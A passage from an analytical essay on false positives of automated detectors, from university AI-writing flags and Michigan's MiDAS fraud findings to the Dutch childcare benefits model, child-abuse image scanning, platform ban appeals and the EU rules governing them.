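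That was one of six complaints involving AI that the OIA summarised in July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In four of the others, universities had also accused students of misusing AI. The OIA upheld two of those four complaints and partly upheld one, and the parties settled the other. These outcomes don't show that universities usually get such cases wrong, because the OIA chose the examples to teach lessons. It also sees few AI cases, and students who receive light penalties may not complain.

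### A fair procedure and how it can fail

The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden on the university to prove misconduct. A detector's flag should therefore only start an investigation. The university should choose its detector, threshold and minimum essay length in advance, then tell the student in writing what it suspects and share the detector's full report.

Staff can go wrong as soon as they see the detector's score. Bassett and colleagues describe how people who see a flag look for dashes, lists and supposedly robotic phrases, then treat them as confirmation. But people wrote that way long before chatbots did, and the detector may have responded to the same features. Some staff also ask a chatbot whether it wrote the essay, which is useless because chatbots can't reliably recognise their own writing.

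The investigator should next ask for notes, drafts and the document's version history. Suppose 60% of honest students can produce a history that shows the essay developing gradually, but only 5% of cheats can. In the running example, 83% of flagged essays are machine-written. Producing such a history would lower the probability that a student's flagged essay is machine-written to 28%, while failing to produce one would raise it to 92%. A university that punished every flagged student without such a history would punish 38 of the 95 innocent students who were flagged.

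Cheats can also fake a history by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay. If 20% of them could do this convincingly, a convincing history would reduce the probability of cheating only to 61%. Students who write on paper or in several programs may have no history. Universities can reduce that problem by telling students before an assignment to keep their drafts, but they also need to read what students submit. In one case, a student supplied earlier versions and the correct sources after a university found fake references. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why this evidence didn't persuade it.

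Fabricated references suggest AI use but don't prove it. Bassett and colleagues point out that a university can treat them as misconduct in their own right. It then doesn't need to decide who or what invented them, though it should still consider whether the student made an honest mistake.

An interview should cover both the essay's content and how the student wrote it. It should happen soon after submission, because people forget what they have written. One university waited so long that the student blamed the delay for doing poorly in the interview. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the university relied on the interview alone, shared none of its evidence beforehand and didn't ask how the student had worked.

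A panel can also misread an interview answer as a confession. One international student told interviewers about using Google to find synonyms, and a misconduct panel later treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA found no such admission in the transcript, though it accepted the university's separate finding that another person had given the student too much help. Someone who reads the transcript before seeing the detector's score might be less likely to misread it.

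Bassett and colleagues argue that even a real confession doesn't validate the detector's flag. They are right that a confession doesn't show how reliable the detector is, and an innocent student might confess in return for a lighter penalty. But a detailed, voluntary account of using AI is strong evidence against the student who gives it.

The investigator should look for evidence of innocence as carefully as for evidence of guilt. In one case, an autistic student said on appeal that the software had flagged an earlier essay and that the university had accepted that AI hadn't written it. That earlier false flag could greatly weaken the new one as evidence. If a detector flags 30% of a student's honest essays, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 90, and the probability that the essay is machine-written falls from 83% to 14%. The disciplinary panel had also compared the disputed essay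 with other work without showing the student all of that work. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university later decided that no misconduct had occurred.

Someone other than the accuser and the investigator should then make the decision and give reasons. A separate decision-maker adds little if they defer to the professor, as Oelze feared had happened in Newby's case. Another person should hear the appeal, and they should be able to reconsider the evidence as well as the procedure. Otherwise an appeal can fail because the student hasn't met the formal grounds, even if the original decision was wrong.

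### Switching the detector off

The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia did so in January 2026. Australian Catholic University had already dropped it in March 2025. The radio station Y94 (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. The procedure can punish even students who are eventually cleared. One nursing student waited six months with her results withheld, which could have kept her from getting a graduate job.

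Bassett and colleagues want universities to stop using detectors altogether, mainly because nobody can verify a flag on a real essay. Forensic examiners face the same problem in real cases and can still measure error rates on items of known origin, so the objection isn't decisive. It is more worrying that few universities seem to have measured detectors' error rates on their own students' work. A committee at Boise State University concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that detectors didn't add enough value to justify adopting them or using their output as evidence of misconduct.

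The main argument for keeping a detector is that without one, lecturers will still suspect students, often wrongly. In the admissions study, staff judged essays from a set in which about half were probably AI-written. GPTZero flagged only 67.8% of the essays they judged to be AI-written. If GPTZero was right, staff were about twice as likely to suspect an AI-written essay as a human-written one. A good detector provides much stronger evidence than that. It can also clear some students who are wrongly suspected, though a pass is weak evidence of innocence if students often use humanisers.

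Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first cap the false positive rate and then choose the detector that misses the least AI text under that cap. They found that Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap with little loss of detection. In the essay example, that cap would still allow about 48 false flags. For 95% of flags to be correct, the cap would have to be about 0.25%.

Even a low cap on the false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.25% of honest essays, but every cheat uses a humaniser that reduces the detection rate to 4%. The detector would flag 20 cheats and 24 innocent students. If only half the cheats used the humaniser and the detector caught 90% of the others, it would flag 235 cheats and the same 24 innocent students, so 91% of flags would be correct. The case for keeping a detector therefore depends on how many students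 evade it, which universities rarely know.

The University of Melbourne keeps Turnitin's detector and says that a high score doesn't automatically lead to an allegation. This policy seems defensible if a university has tested the detector on its own students' writing and can investigate flags properly. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI, suggests that universities should publish the false positive rate they assume and consider it alongside the number of essays they check. At a rate of 0.25%, a university that checks 190,000 honest essays a year will wrongly flag about 475. If it can't investigate those cases promptly and fairly, it should switch the detector off.

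## Sanctions by public agencies and online platforms

Platforms and benefit agencies often impose the sanction first and look at the evidence only if someone complains. A platform that scans billions of messages can't interview everyone it flags, as a university can with the students it suspects. Someone who ignores an account ban or an automated benefit decision normally loses, unlike a criminal defendant, who can say nothing and still be acquitted. If an unchallenged decision was wrong, nobody records the mistake.

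### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's $52 million computer system, MiDAS, flagged at least 53,633 cases of suspected unemployment fraud, and may have accused that many people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the fraud findings the state re-examined were wrong. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

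The 93% is a share of the reviewed accusations, not a false positive rate. A more cautious assumption is that half of the 53,633 findings were wrong. If the agency also handled a million honest claims in the same period, the false positive rate would be only 2.7%, but nearly 27,000 people would have been falsely accused.

A later count was lower. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of a set of 28,000 cases and reversed 47.5% of them, according to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would seem to have earned $500 a week throughout, so an accurate claim would look fraudulent.

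That mistake was in the rule, so software that applied the rule perfectly would still have accused honest people. A reversal doesn't always establish innocence, though. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate, so some cases were reversed only because nobody could prove fraud.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, over wages, tax refunds and other assets that the state had seized without due process. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it let them seek damages (State of Michigan, 2022).

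In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system. About 3,000 people qualified, although the agency had first estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Counting successful plaintiffs would therefore greatly understate the number of errors.

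### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2021, Amnesty International found that these officials received no explanation for an application's high score.

The model's features included whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in December 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. If foreign applicants got higher scores for the same paperwork, officials would check more of them and find more of their mistakes, which could make the model seem right.

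But a high score should have led only to a check. Much of the harm came from what the authority did next. Under its reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Even a model that identified incorrect applications perfectly would have helped put those families into debt.

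Officials made matters worse by treating mistakes as fraud, stopping payments before they had finished investigating, and refusing payment plans to parents they considered grossly negligent. They also investigated all the customers of some childcare agencies together, regardless of each parent's score. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, a figure that covers harm from the whole system and not only from the model's false positives.

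To isolate the model's errors, auditors would need to check a random sample of applications without knowing their scores. They could then see how often high-scoring applications were incorrect, and whether the model scored foreign parents too highly. They would need to review the penalties separately, because correctly predicting that a form contains mistakes is no evidence that the applicant meant to cheat.

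### Known images and new ones

Platforms look for known child abuse images by comparing each picture's perceptual hash, a kind of numerical fingerprint, with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. Similar pictures get similar hashes, so a resized copy should still match. To find new images, companies train classifiers on examples, much as they train text detectors.

Chance mistakes in hash matching seem to be extremely rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, a widely used matching tool, has a false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. If that rate applies to each item scanned, the 9.6 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2024 would produce about one false match every five years. Microsoft nonetheless reported reversed decisions involving 34 items. Mistakes may therefore mostly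 have other causes, such as a harmless picture wrongly added to the list used for matching.

The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the software. Struppek and colleagues made harmless pictures match in Apple's proposed system, and showed that slight changes to a listed picture could stop the system from recognising it. Apple planned to require about 30 matches before reviewing an account, and put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion a year. But someone who can plant one picture on a phone can probably plant 30, so that figure offered little reassurance about framing. A human reviewer would be more useful, at least if the planted pictures were obviously harmless. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

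Classifiers make many more mistakes than hash matching does. The Commission repeats a claim by Thorn, a non-profit that develops detection tools, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier detects 90% of abuse images, both figures can be true only if about 10% of the images it examines show abuse.

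The proportion on an ordinary service is far lower. Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed as abuse material. If that were the true base rate, a billion items would include 2,700 abuse images. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 2,430 of them along with about a million innocent items, so about one flag in 400 would be correct. Microsoft's figure excludes material it didn't detect, but even if the true rate were ten times as high, only about 2.4% of flags would be correct. The false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 41 million for 99% of flags to be correct at the original base rate.

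Companies need people to review what a classifier flags, or a way to examine only suspicious material. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 12,614 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material that came from hash matching, and 2,018 that came from its classifier for new images. These counts don't show how many reports were correct.

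### What companies count as an error

Companies that scan messages in the EU have to report error rates, but the Commission found that they calculate them differently.

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flagged items that a reviewer did not confirm as abuse | 18 of 1,576 (1.1%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.5%) |
| Meta | Items restored, out of all items acted on | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.3%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.1%) |
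| Yubo | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

Google's figures cover hash matching, while figures from Yubo, a social app, cover new images and grooming (approaching children to abuse them). Meta's figures depend on who appealed. None of these is a false positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of innocent items each company scanned. LinkedIn calculated its reported error rate of 0% from zero appeals and zero reversals.

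Google's method also counts a flag as correct if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the software. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's infection at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and found no crime. A father in Texas had a very similar experience.

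Google refused to restore either account, even after police cleared the men. The San Francisco father lost his email, photographs and phone number, which also made it harder for the police investigator to reach him. A reviewer may see what a picture shows but be unable to tell why someone took it. Asking the father for an explanation and a doctor's letter before closing the account would have helped. Under the cost rule, a report that could start a criminal investigation needs much stronger evidence than a request for an explanation does.

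### The EU's scanning law

In July 2026 the EU renewed a temporary law that lets messaging services voluntarily scan messages for child abuse until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan under it. The law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

A permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German diplomatic cable listing at least nine governments that want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known images, and to require prior approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) explains that Parliament insists that the approval come from a judge.

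Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the talks for the governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association fears this would allow scanning on people's own phones before messages are encrypted. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December but still disagreed on important points less than a week earlier. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

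Targeting would greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If one in 1,000 images on suspects' accounts showed abuse, 47% of the flags from the classifier described above would be correct, compared with about 0.24% at the base rate implied by Microsoft's figures. But targeted searches would miss people whom nobody yet suspects. The Commission credits voluntary reporting with helping to protect many children, though the countries' figures for identified children often mix online cases with others. It concluded that there wasn't enough data to judge definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, but added that nothing indicated it was disproportionate.

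Scanning only unencrypted messages also leaves people an obvious way to avoid detection, which is to use an encrypted service. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. The clearing house attributes part of the overall fall in reports to services adopting encryption, so fewer reports don't show that there was less abuse. Scanning everyone's phone could cover encrypted messages too, but it would give attackers a copy of the software to study and expose far more innocent people to its errors.

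### Why a reversal rate isn't a false positive rate

Suppose a platform has 10 million honest accounts and 100,000 abusive ones. Its detector flags 0.5% of the honest accounts and 90% of the abusive ones, and the platform bans every flagged account. Of the people banned, 10% of the innocent appeal and 30% of those win, while 2% of the guilty appeal and 5% of those win.

| | Honest | Abusive | Total |
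|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 50,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 1,800 | 6,800 |
| Bans reversed | 1,500 | 90 | 1,590 |

The platform could accurately say that it reversed only 1.1% of its bans, and a critic could accurately say that it reversed 23% of the bans that people appealed. Neither figure shows that 36% of the bans were wrong or that the false positive rate was 0.5%. If the platform made its appeal form so awkward that half as many people used it, reversals would fall to 0.6% of bans without any improvement in the detector.

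Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude show how hard real reversal rates are to interpret. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

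The success rate of appeals more than doubled. Anthropic may have banned a larger proportion of innocent users, or it may have become better at recognising its mistakes. The mix of bans could also have changed, since they include accounts from countries where the company doesn't offer its service. In both periods, about 97% of banned users didn't appeal. Some presumably knew they were guilty, while others may have opened another account.

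Reversal rates across the EU are much higher. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms overturned about 30% of them. The error rate across all moderation decisions may be lower, because people are more likely to contest decisions they think they can overturn.

Another problem with independent appeals is that platforms do not always supply the disputed material. Appeals Centre Europe reviews disputes with Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it decided 88% of roughly 10,300 cases for the user in the year to March 2026, but most of those users won by default because the platform had not supplied the material. When the centre could see the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

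Banned users fared worst. The centre received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 were eligible, but it could examine the relevant material in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. These cases are too few to show how many of the other suspensions were wrong, and they may not be representative if platforms find it easier to supply evidence in some kinds of case. The centre can't hear disputes about child abuse material, so it couldn't have helped someone in the position of the two fathers.

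### Auditing flagged and unflagged items

An audit can measure a detector's errors without waiting for appeals. The auditor mixes random samples of flagged and unflagged items, and reviewers judge each item without knowing the detector's decision. For example, if a platform flags 20,000 of 10 million public posts, the auditor samples from both the 20,000 flagged posts and the 9.98 million unflagged ones.

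| | Flagged posts | Unflagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the platform | 20,000 | 9,980,000 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Detector wrong in the sample | 150 (15%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Estimated errors on the platform | 3,000 | 9,980 |

The platform therefore correctly flagged about 17,000 posts and missed 9,980, a detection rate of 63%. The 3,000 false flags are about 0.03% of the innocent posts. Sampling only the flagged posts would have shown that 85% of flags were correct, but not how many posts the platform missed.

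The estimate of missed posts is rough because it comes from only ten examples. Given sampling error alone, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 78%. A simple random sample is almost useless for rarer material. At Microsoft's rate of about three items in a million, a sample of 10,000 unflagged items would probably include no abuse images. The auditor can instead sample more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This helps less with evasion, since a successfully disguised item may score very low.

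Audits of private messages also require someone to read innocent people's conversations. It therefore seems better to audit the flagged messages and estimate misses from a validation study using test items, including attacks by specified types of attackers. Benefit claims are easier to audit because the agency already holds the files. American unemployment agencies routinely investigate random samples of both paid and denied claims, and a similar check of MiDAS's fraud findings could have exposed its problems early.

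Reviewers need enough information to judge a case correctly. If they see only the photograph that the software analyzed, they may repeat its mistakes, as may a fraud investigator who never contacts the claimant. An audit should therefore investigate some cases more fully, and the agency or platform should suspend sanctions if the flags prove unreliable.

### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers error reporting and appeals. Platforms must tell users why they removed something or suspended an account, and whether they used automation. Users have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't leave the complaint entirely to software. Users can also go to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe, though its decisions don't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from many of these duties.

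Platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* standardised these reports.

Data collection started in July 2025, and the first standardised reports were due in early 2026. They give accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate) for each service and language, according to Maynard, who has combined reports from 33 services.

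Accuracy is less useful than precision or recall, as it was for the essay detector. Precision and recall are informative if the platform measured them on random samples rather than on appeals. Readers would also need the number of items scanned to work out the false positive rate. The Act sets no maximum error rate, and its reporting duty doesn't specifically require tests against attempts to evade detection.

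The AI Act addresses attacks only on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to make the system err. These measures could cover both evasion and framing, although the article doesn't specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand.

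The high-risk list includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, so a deepfake detector used in a criminal investigation would probably be covered. The list also includes polygraphs and similar tools, and systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the Dutch model would probably have qualified. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so a platform's detector generally falls outside Article 15 even if it can deprive someone of their livelihood.

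Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do preparatory work and don't materially influence decisions. An agency might claim this exemption for its detector because an official makes the final decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so the exemption should be unavailable for most models that score benefit claimants. It could matter more for a detector that examines only a recording.

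These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including police evidence and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Until then, people in the EU who are accused on the basis of such systems have to rely mainly on data protection law, national rules of evidence and ordinary administrative appeals.
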